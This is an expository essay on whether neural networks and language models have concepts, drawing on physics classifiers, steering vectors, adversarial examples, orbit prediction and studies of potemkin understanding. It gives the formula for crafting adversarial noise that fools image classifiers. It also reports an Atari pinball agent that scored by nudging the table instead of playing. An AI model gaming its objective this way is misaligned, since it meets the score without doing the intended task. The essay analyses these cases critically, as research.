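In a particle collider, detectors measure the energy and momentum of the particles that fly out of a collision. The particles of most interest usually decay before they reach a detector. If a particle A has decayed into B and C, physicists can calculate its mass from theirs and their motion:

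m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

Here E is energy and p is momentum, which has a direction. The units are chosen so that the speed of light is 1. Suppose B and C are very light and each has an energy of 5 and a momentum of size 5. Then m_A is 10 if they fly off in opposite directions, because their momenta cancel, and 0 if they fly in the same direction, because their momenta add up to 10. Finding m_A therefore requires combining several measurements. Physicists call quantities calculated this way high-level variables and the measurements behind them low-level variables.

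In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested whether a network needs people to calculate the high-level variables for it. They used a shallow network with one hidden layer and a deep network with five layers. In one task, networks had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from collisions that produced top quarks and left the same kinds of particles behind. The data for this task had 21 low-level variables and seven high-level variables, and the high-level variables were all reconstructed masses. A second task involved particles predicted by supersymmetry.

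The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the probability that the network rates a random event of the wanted kind above a random background event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and network | Low-level variables | High-level variables | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Higgs, shallow | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Heavy Higgs, deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Supersymmetry, shallow | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
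| Supersymmetry, deep | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.876 |

In the Higgs task, adding the physicists' high-level variables raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 and the deep network's by only 0.005. A shallow network with 10,000 hidden units still reached only 0.790 on the low-level variables, so size does not explain the difference. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the deep network learns the information in the high-level variables by itself.

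The deep network may have discovered something other than the seven masses. It did much worse when it received only the masses, so the momenta must contain useful information that the masses leave out. A network that found another combination of momenta that separates the events at least as well would produce the same scores. Baldi and colleagues showed that networks can learn to approximate the seven masses when trained to do so, but this doesn't show that the classifier calculates them.

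The supersymmetry results are weaker still. Some of the particles in these collisions escape unseen, so physicists cannot reconstruct the intermediate masses and instead use other high-level variables. The deep network beat the shallow one by only 0.005 on the low-level variables, and adding the high-level variables helped both networks little. Baldi and colleagues think there may be little left to find in that task. The evidence that depth lets a network find high-level information therefore comes mainly from the Higgs task.

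### Flattening the data

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, tried to find out which variable a classifier depends on by removing it from the data. They called the method data planing, after the tool that carpenters use to smooth wood. It gives each event a weight,

weight = 1 / (C × height of the histogram at the event's value)

where C is a constant that is the same for both kinds of event. Suppose there are 1,000 signal events, which contain the new particle, and 900 of them fall in a bin of high masses and 100 in a bin of low masses. For 1,000 background events it is the other way round. Calling every high-mass event "signal" would then be right 90 percent of the time. With C = 1, each signal event in the high bin gets a weight of 1/900 and each one in the low bin a weight of 1/100. The total weight in each bin is now 1, and the same holds for the background.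 An event's mass bin no longer gives any clue to its kind, and the rule is right only half the time.

The researchers simulated a new particle, Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. The background was the same pairs produced by photons. A deep network trained on energies and momenta had an AUC of 0.989. After planing for mass, the AUC was 0.494, about chance.

In another version, Z′ interacted unequally with particles of different handedness, and electrons and positrons tended to come out at different angles to the beam. After planing for mass alone, a network without hidden layers scored 0.627. When the researchers also planed for the difference in rapidity, a quantity related to these angles, that network scored 0.524 and a deep one scored 0.532. Boge calls this guesswork. The scores are close to that, but the deep network's score varied by only about 0.0025 between training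 runs, so a little information probably remained. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether it came from the physics or from sorting the events into bins.

The researchers trained new networks on the planed data and never altered the network that scored 0.989, although Boge writes that they removed information from the network after training. The failure of a network trained on planed data shows that the data lacked something, which is weaker evidence about internal states than an ablation would provide.

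In the first version of the experiment, physicists knew that the two kinds of event differed only in mass, so any classifier had to fall to chance once that difference was removed. The network without hidden layers also did, dropping from 0.746 to 0.506. The original deep network therefore used differences in mass in some way, but it remains open whether it had a state that stood for mass. Chang and colleagues illustrate this gap with a network that learns to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network's border comes out roughly circular, but the network has no way of identifying it as a circle.

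Planing can also change more than the chosen variable. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) applied it to jets, narrow sprays of particles, and found that it also made signal and background more alike in one of the network's inputs, though not in all of them. *Jet-Images* (2015), which introduced the weighting scheme, warns that it produces a "non-physical phase space", a mix of events unlike any that real collisions would produce. A drop in performance may therefore have more than one cause. Setting a unit to zero in a trained network avoids these problems, because the data and all the parameters stay the same.

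### Steering language models

Researchers now often intervene on language models by steering them. They choose a pattern v and add it to the activations h of one layer while the model processes text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In the best-known early case, from 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then mentioned the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can cause talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence that the feature works like the concept, because someone who has the concept can also discuss other subjects without mentioning the bridge.

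Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for internal states that correspond to relations such as *antonym*. They gave two Llama 3.1 models lists of example pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word whose opposite the model had to supply. They compared two ways of finding these states.

One method, activation patching, was applied to attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The researchers recorded each head's activity while the model read a list of correctly matched word pairs. They then inserted that activity while the model read a scrambled list, where "house" might be paired with "cold", and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They added up the typical activity of the most effective heads to get a function vector.

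In the other method, the researchers looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, whether the questions were in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. They did not consider the heads' effect on the answer. Adding up the activity of the best three heads gave a concept vector.

Adding the function vector for *antonym* to a prompt without examples produced the right answer 58 percent of the time in the larger model and 50 percent in the smaller one. Adding the concept vector produced the right answer 2 percent of the time in the larger model and 14 percent in the smaller one. Concept vectors did better when the prompt contained a confusing mixture of antonyms and French translations, where they made an antonym more likely. With these prompts, a concept vector taken from French questions worked better than the corresponding function vector.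 Vectors of either kind taken from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect.

The concept vector sometimes encoded the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong. The model had apparently represented the relation but failed to use it or to find the right word. Patching did not identify these states even when Opielka and colleagues (2026) repeated it with French and multiple-choice questions added, since 89 percent of the top 100 heads stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms that produce the answers are largely separate from those that encode the relation abstractly.

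This complicates the search for a proxy for *antonym*, which would have to play the concept's causal role. Function vectors have larger causal effects than concept vectors, but each is tied to a format, while concept vectors are stable enough to resemble a concept. There may be no single compact pattern that plays the whole role across formats.

For *previous* and *next*, the team found no stable state. The larger model still answered 98 percent of questions about lists such as the days of the week. On reordered alphabets, tested with 20 prompts each, its accuracy on "next" problems fell from 35 percent for the normal alphabet to 10 percent after two changes of order and to 0 after ten. This fits the idea that it had memorised lists. But the team searched only for patterns that can be found by adding and comparing activations in a simple way, so they could have missed a more complicated state.

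### Side effects and rival explanations

An intervention is informative only if it changes the intended state and little else. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, doubt that setting a concept to zero in an image classifier meets this condition. Doing so may leave some of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. It may also put the network into a state that real images never produce, where its output can change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

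In the small network that compares two colours, zero is a harmless value for h₁ because every matching pair produces it. But if a unit's activation were 0.5 when there are no trees and 1 when there are, setting it to zero would give the later layers a value they had never received in training, rather than the 0.5 that represents "no trees".

Kumar and Ahuja base these objections on argument and on earlier work about deleting parts of pictures, and do not measure how often zeroing goes wrong. In Bau and colleagues' picture generator, switching off 20 random units changed its pictures' distance from real photographs by 0.01, which is some evidence that zeroing units does not generally disrupt that network. This control cannot show that the tree units affect only trees.

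Even perfectly clean interventions would leave a separate problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if researchers intervene on one layer and look only at the output, infinitely many patterns can steer a model to equivalent behaviour. Some changes to a layer do not affect the output, so adding any of them to a successful steering pattern gives another successful one.

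The small network shows how this happens. Its output is h₁ + h₂, and both hidden units are at 0 when the network is shown two red objects. Steering can then change the output from 0 to 1 by adding 1 to h₁, 1 to h₂, 0.5 to each, or any other pair of numbers that sum to 1. But h₁ normally indicates that the first object is green and the second red, and h₂ indicates the reverse. An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which of these the steering pattern represented.

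The paper therefore recommends structural constraints in addition to tests of behaviour. In the small network, such a constraint could rule out adding 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂, because the cut-off at zero prevents any real input from producing a negative activation. It would still allow every pair of positive numbers that sum to 1.

More kinds of output would narrow the choice further. If the network had a second output that computed h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to h₁ would raise that output by 1, adding 1 to h₂ would lower it by 1, and adding 0.5 to each would leave it unchanged. Clinicians have a similar reason to test an Alzheimer's patient on naming, sorting and definitions, because a failure at naming alone could have several causes.

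## Tests outside the tasks a network was trained for

Under the published definition, a state is a mere proxy only if it fails at some task that the concept would serve. Researchers look for such failures by changing a task until a network that did well on it fails. Explaining a failure is harder than finding one, because the network may never have had the concept, or may have it but misapply it.

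### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse that seemed to count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. An investigation found that he was watching his trainer for subtle cues. More sums from the same trainer would never have exposed this, but a questioner who did not know the answers could have, having no cues to give.

Engineers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds by using features that are unreliable outside its training and test data. They normally test a network on examples held back from training. These examples come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental cues, so a network that relies on the cues passes the test.

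Boge takes his main example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who in 2019 examined a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues down to the pixels. This produces a map of the parts of the picture that mattered. The flippers, which a player normally uses to hit the ball, had no relevance on this map. The network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using them, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would register a tilt after a few strong pushes, and the player would probably lose the ball.

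Such maps can mislead. In the small network that compares two colours, a green first object and a red second one give the inputs 1 and 0. The method attributes the whole output to the first object because an input of 0 contributes nothing. But the output also depends on the second object, since it would fall to 0 if that object were green too. The conclusion about pinball is safer because it is also based on what the network did with the ball.

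Boge says that the network developed an erroneous proxy for *pinball*, according to which pinball is mostly about nudging the table. He predicts, but does not show, that it would fail badly on a realistic table. He grants, citing Buckner, that human players might exploit the same flaw. A person who did so would still have the concept of pinball. The network was trained to score points, and nothing in the game made the flippers a better way to score than nudging. The case shows that a high score does not require playing pinball as people understand it, but it is little evidence of what the same network would have learned from a table that penalizes excessive nudging.

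Physicists have a similar problem when they train networks to recognise particles that nobody has observed. The training data come from simulations, which have to assume a mass for the new particle. Suppose that the assumed mass is 10 in some unit. A network can then learn to flag any collision with a reconstructed mass near 10. It will do well on further simulated collisions and miss a real particle of the same kind with a mass of 14. Boge cites Kasieczka and Shih (2020) for two remedies. One is to train on suitably altered examples, and the other is to add a penalty to the loss. In simplified form, the second is

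loss = classification error + λ × correlation between output and mass

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network must then find features that identify the particle whatever its mass. Without the remedy, the network may represent mass perfectly well, and its mistake is to link one value of mass to the verdict "new particle". The remedy also depends on physicists suspecting mass in the first place, since nobody can penalise reliance on a feature they have not thought of.

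### Pictures altered to cause mistakes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After the researchers added faint noise, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon with greater confidence than before.

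The noise looks random, but the researchers had calculated it. Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, L is the loss and ε is a small number. For each pixel, the sign is +1 if raising its value would raise the loss and −1 if lowering it would. Every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

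These tiny changes add up. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the sum by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the sum by about 0.016. A network can therefore be insensitive to faint random noise but still vulnerable to noise designed for it. Some pictures also cause mistakes without being designed to, for instance because they show an object in a strange pose or against an unusual background.

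Boge relies on two findings to argue that an obvious defence, training the network on adversarial examples with the correct labels, does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues (2019) studied "unforeseen attacks", in which a network that has learned to cope with one kind of alteration meets another, such as simulated snow or fog. The network will probably still fail on the new kind. Heavier snow was also not generally more likely to cause a mistake, although it hides more of the object from a person.

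The other finding concerns "blind spots". These are inputs that a network classifies correctly even though they are unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the unlikeness in the activations of a hidden layer. In simplified notation,

d(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ over the k nearest training pictures

where h(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and the vertical bars stand for the distance between two such lists. People have no trouble recognising pictures with a high d. But small shifts and rescalings of the pixel values were enough to make the network misclassify them, and earlier training on adversarial examples did not help.

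All these experiments are from 2021 or earlier, so their failure rates do not apply to the systems of 2026. They matter to the study of concepts less for these rates than for showing that a network can classify ordinary pictures very well using methods that fail in cases where people still recognize what is shown.

### Pixel patterns or alien concepts

Boge explains the failures without mentioning concepts. During training, he says, the activations of hidden units come to correlate with distinctive patterns of pixels in pictures that people see as, say, pandas. If this correlation is weak for a picture, a change that people hardly notice can remove it, and the activations then stop contributing to the right label. He compares this to an escaped convict who gets past a police officer by putting on a little make-up. Saying that the officer has alien concepts would be a contrived explanation.

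Boge also imagines a variation on the tests of the parrot Alex. In this version, Alex has seen no round things except perfect circles, but he still recognises a yellow ellipse as round. Someone then changes the ellipse's proportions slightly and makes the yellow a little darker, and Alex no longer recognises it as round. Boge concludes that Alex would only have grouped certain compound stimuli into limited classes, which is not enough to have the concept *round*.

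The change of colour makes this example persuasive. A creature with the concept *round* can separate shape from colour, so a darker yellow should not matter. If the change of shape alone had caused the mistake, we could just as well say that Alex drew the boundary of *round* more narrowly than we do. Still, one failure would prove little, since the real Alex also made mistakes with unfamiliar objects and this is no reason to deny him the concept *same*.

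The comparison is also unequal because it sets the network's worst case against the parrot's ordinary performance. An attacker with full access to a network can calculate which tiny changes to an input will do the most damage, but nobody can calculate which shade of yellow would most confuse a parrot. Animals and people may also have weaknesses that such a calculation would reveal.

Someone who thinks networks have concepts could reply that those concepts are alien to us. Boge thinks this is a stretch, but a result he cites gives it some support. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise well. Such a feature may help a network identify pandas in new photographs, even though a small change to the pixels may destroy it. What counts as a small change depends on what people can see, so Ilyas and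 colleagues describe such features as fragile only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

If they are right, the panda is not a clear case of Clever Hans. Hans lost his cues when his trainer was absent, whereas these features are also present in new photographs. Boge accepts that such features might sometimes be useful rather than misleading. But on the modest account, a useful feature is not a concept, even an alien one, unless it also combines with other concepts and supports various inferences. A classifier's response to fine patterns of pixels gives no evidence that these features do either.

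In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) doubt that people will ever understand the "concepts" of networks. They argue that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and face many different tasks. A simple classifier has one task, for which shortcuts may be enough, and its training never requires communication. This is a good reason not to expect human concepts in GoogLeNet, but a weaker one for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate.

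Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could predict which wrong labels a network was likely to give to adversarial pictures. Buckner draws on such experiments to argue that the usual evaluation may be biased against networks, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot add that a picture merely resembles a gibbon in some respects. Boge replies that the experiments covered only adversarial examples that still roughly match what people can recognise, and so cannot explain the rest. The panda example supports Boge, because GoogLeNet had "panda" on its list and had just used it, so the limited choice of labels cannot explain the switch to "gibbon".

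### Gaps and slips

People also make mistakes with concepts they have. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer that a language model lacks an ability because it fails at a task at which people succeed. This inference is valid only if abilities are all-or-nothing. If they come in degrees, a failure may show only that the model's ability is weaker or less reliable, and its successes also count as evidence. Boge's definition is all-or-nothing too, so it doesn't help distinguish a network that lacks a concept proxy from one that has it but sometimes makes mistakes.

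How far the test inputs are from the training data also matters. Freiesleben and König point out that models which fit the same data equally well often give different outputs for inputs unlike the training data. They compare testing a model on such inputs to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, which may get an answer, but not a very useful one. They accept such tests as a way of finding bugs or checking robustness. On this view, a failure on unfamiliar pictures is a real weakness but poor evidence about how the network handles familiar ones.

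A pattern of mistakes is more informative than a single mistake. A missing concept should cause mistakes in many tasks that require it, while a slip is usually isolated and the person who made it can often correct it. Two studies from 2025 tested for such patterns with many related questions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had discovered that they move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

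F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned from 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

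The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. The network's force predictions were poor, although a network that already worked with masses and distances should have needed little more training.

In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The task was feasible, because the program found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

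The same team studied networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. Yet when the researchers trained a network of this kind further to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It apparently represented enough of the board to choose a move. Such a state fits the idea of a proxy well, because it functions as a representation of the board in one task but fails in another. The earlier training did help with other questions, though. After further training, the transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a copy without the earlier training.

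In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the orbit network failed for reasons engineers can fix. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of numbers that was random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned how the bins were arranged, with an R² of about 0.86. This left it without accurate distances, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

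Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates into their own networks as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, and used linear probes to test whether its activations contained the force or the measurements of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
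|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with a long record had thus learned something closer to Kepler's account, and they predicted orbits more accurately than the networks with a short record. The researchers had to give a network less information to bring it closer to Newton's account.

The high value for force is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step,

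next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and a planet's acceleration is proportional to the force on it. A network that predicts well from two positions must calculate something equivalent to the last term, so a probe is likely to find the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simplified version of the original data and that probes show only what a network implicitly encodes. A stronger reply would show that their two-position network learns to report forces from a few examples, which is the test the original network failed.

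In Boge's terms, the original network probably had no proxy for *force*, because a network that predicts positions by continuing a curve does not use force even in its training task. Kepler would also have failed the test, although he had the concept of an ellipse. A network can therefore fail this test of forces and still have a proxy for a different concept. It is uncertain whether the original network had one for *ellipse*, because it represented positions so poorly.

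Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training texts certainly included Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model could fail because it did not infer what it was supposed to calculate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

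### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the reason why short exams work for people. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the misunderstandings. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. In their notation, S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f in F_h,

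f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

An interpretation of a concept sorts its possible uses into valid and invalid ones. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. Correct answers to the keystone questions show that a language model has the correct interpretation only if the model's possible misunderstandings are of the same kinds as people's. A model that answers these questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation has "potemkin understanding". For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

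To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly used it incorrectly.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
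| Decide whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The published score of 0.55 for the first task is double the error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. The table gives the error rate before doubling, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

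These rates are high, but the study did not measure how often people fail after giving a correct definition. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from an online forum and the right answers were the opinions of behavioural scientists. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy still overlook it in a post about a quarrel.

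A definition may also be too weak a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. Their standard for success was strict, however, because a model had to answer ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right in only about 35 percent of attempts.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. Someone with a consistent misunderstanding of haiku would approve their own faulty poems. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30 percent, so a consistent misunderstanding cannot explain their mistakes. These models may use different internal states to produce examples and to recognise them.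 Opielka and colleagues found a similar difference between the states behind open-ended and multiple-choice answers. But o3-mini contradicted itself in less than 2 percent of cases, so language models do not inevitably have this problem.

Another test gave almost the opposite ranking for these models. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. o3-mini gave the wrong grade in 33 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 in 18 percent. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, their results should agree more closely. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the score on the second test as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer. But a model can also make mistakes about concepts it understands. In one of their examples, the model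 had to work out how two distant cousins were related, and it could get this wrong by miscounting generations even if it knew what a second cousin is.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, but more recent work finds related failures. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions that the researchers had falsified, for instance by leaving out something essential. In 78 cases, two models that reason step by step before answering both accepted a false definition that at least one model without this step had rejected. Some of these failures look like slips, because sometimes a model wrote down the information that showed the definition to be false and accepted it anyway. Some of the cases would also be hard for people. One falsified definition described a mode of operation in which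 "the interaction resembles a human dialog" but left out who was interacting, so it also covered interaction between two machines.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that 21 language models and people listed for abstract concepts. The models listed fewer properties related to internal states than people did. Their lists correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models did no better. Yet when the models rated concepts instead, they showed a reasonable grasp of the same categories, and two Gemma models contained features selective for them. The models apparently encode distinctions that their lists do not reflect. It is also unclear whether the lists count as a failure under Boge's definition. A model that associates *justice* with different properties than most people do has a different emphasis, and showing that its state is only a proxy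 would require finding a task that it fails as a result.

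## Whether language models combine and revise concepts as people do

A network can fail a task because one of its states isn't linked to another. Boge's second argument for caution is about whether networks can acquire new links of this kind. People can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to other meaningful concepts. Boge calls this capacity semantic plasticity, and he doubts that present networks have it.

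Boge takes an example from Gadi Singer, a vice president at Intel Labs. Students starting a first course in epigenetics, the study of how cells switch genes on and off without altering the DNA sequence, may know only that the word sounds like "genetics". In time they connect it to prions, to the spools that DNA winds around, and to the effects of diabetes on immune cells. Singer holds that in deep learning, by contrast, an object has a fixed number of dimensions, or independent features it can have. Boge adds that the new links have to lead to something meaningful, so a student who saw a random flash of light whenever she heard "epigenetics" would not have enriched her concept.

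Boge also draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued in 1993 that a network does not have concepts merely because people can interpret its states in terms of them. Clark required "structure-transforming generalisation", in which a system adapts its old way of solving problems to a new kind of case. A classifier that labels new photographs of dogs only applies old knowledge to new cases. To recognise a dog from a furry leg sticking out from behind a door, it would have to use the connection between *dog*, *leg* and *fur*, which it may not have learned in training.

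### What stays fixed, and when

The argument rests on two limits, that a network's layout is fixed and that training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss engineers chose in advance. The loss matters only during training. When people later use a language model, its weights stay fixed and only its activations vary with the text. A student has no separate training phase, because she uses the concept *epigenetics* in the same lectures that enrich it.

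Boge does not put much weight on the fixed layout, since a brain also has a finite number of neurons and connections. Research on language models gives another reason not to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a layer has room for more features than neurons because two features hardly disturb each other if their directions, or patterns of activity, are nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Beckmann and Queloz cite an estimate that 100 neurons have room for 100,000 directions within two degrees of perpendicular. The estimate is too high, because some pair among so many directions must be almost six degrees from perpendicular, but the layers of large models have thousands of neurons. The links between features are in the weights, so adding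 a link requires different weights but no new neurons. For example, when the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, a layer can add patterns for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937".

Boge is more concerned about the loss. He grants that a loss can have several terms, such as the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. But he thinks this is very unlike a person who practises arithmetic first and the guitar afterwards. For a language model, the loss in the main phase of training is

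loss = average of −log P(correct next token)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69 to the average, and if it gives a probability of 0.9, the token contributes 0.11. Text includes sums, guitar chords and lecture notes on epigenetics, so a model has to get better at predicting all of them to lower the average.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it can do. Developers also train chatbots on sample conversations and on people's rankings of answers, so next-token prediction is not their only training objective. More importantly, the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. For example, natural selection favours traits that lead to more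 offspring, but it produced humans, who can also play the guitar.

A narrower argument that still holds is that developers choose what a model trains on and when training stops, whereas a student can notice that she doesn't understand prions, read about them and remember what she reads. Boge expects systems with several kinds of input to strengthen the case for concepts, and such systems are now common. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature became active for images of the bridge as well as for descriptions in several languages. A text-only model lacks such links between kinds of input. Because these links also form in training, they make a model's concepts broader but no easier to revise.

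### Learning a new term from the prompt

A language model can learn a new term from a prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt explains that a "florp" is a plant that flowers only after a fire, the model can advise against keeping one in a damp greenhouse, even though the word never appeared in its training data.

*Learning without training* (2025) proves that a model that reads a prompt gives the same output as a model with slightly different weights that does not read it. For example, suppose that a unit passes on its activation multiplied by a weight of 2. Without the definition of "florp", its activation would be 4 and it would pass on 8. The definition raises the activation to 6, so the unit passes on 12. A weight of 3 would have given the same 12 without the definition. For another word, the definition might raise the activation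 from 10 to 12, so the unit would pass on 24, and the equivalent weight would be 2.4. No single new weight could replace the definition in both cases, and the model's actual weights stay the same throughout.

Whether this is enrichment depends partly on what happens inside the model. *ICLR* (2025) tested a language model on long lists of familiar words, each standing for a place on a graph. The lists followed random walks, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. When the prompt was long enough, the arrangement of the model's internal states for the words suddenly changed to match the graph instead of the words' usual meanings. For words that already have a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared but did not override the old one.

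The relations among the model's internal states change, so the model is doing more than imitating the prompt's wording. But the change is temporary, because a new conversation starts with the same weights and has no trace of the florp unless someone supplies the text again.

Some people with amnesia can likewise follow an explanation for a few minutes and then lose it, and nobody concludes that they lack the concepts they acquired before their illness. A model's inability to keep what it learns from a prompt is therefore weak evidence that it acquired no concepts in training. It is better evidence that the model has not acquired "florp" as a concept, since the modest account requires concepts to have some stability. That account also requires concepts to be revisable, but does not specify whether the thinker must revise them. Developers can revise a model's lasting states by training it further,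 but the model has no comparable way to revise them in ordinary use.

### What makes an object "wudsy"

A florp comes with a definition, but people often have to work out a concept from examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested whether language models can do this too. They adapted a 2016 experiment in which Piantadosi and colleagues showed people small sets of objects and asked which ones were "wudsy". The objects differed in size, colour and shape, and people saw the right answers after each set. The models instead read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", along with the correct labels for all earlier sets.

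Of the 112 rules for what counts as wudsy, 34 combined features with *and*, *or*, *not* and *xor* ("one or the other but not both"). The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object", and needed first-order logic, which adds *some* and *all*. Each rule came with about 75 objects. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of those objects, when a learner had seen most of the evidence.

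| Learner | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that involve the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 69.7% |

On the simpler rules, the best models did at least as well as people. The scores for the harder rules are less informative. In a shorter version of the test, GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 70.9 percent on these rules and people scored 75.3 percent, so a learner can be right fairly often without having found the rule.

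In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before it sorted each new set. Its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated for 96.3 percent of objects under the simpler rules and 95.5 percent in a sample of the harder ones. The agreement was much better than in the "potemkin" study by Mancoridis and colleagues, where models often misapplied concepts they had correctly defined. But GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1 percent of the simpler rules and for none of the harder ones.

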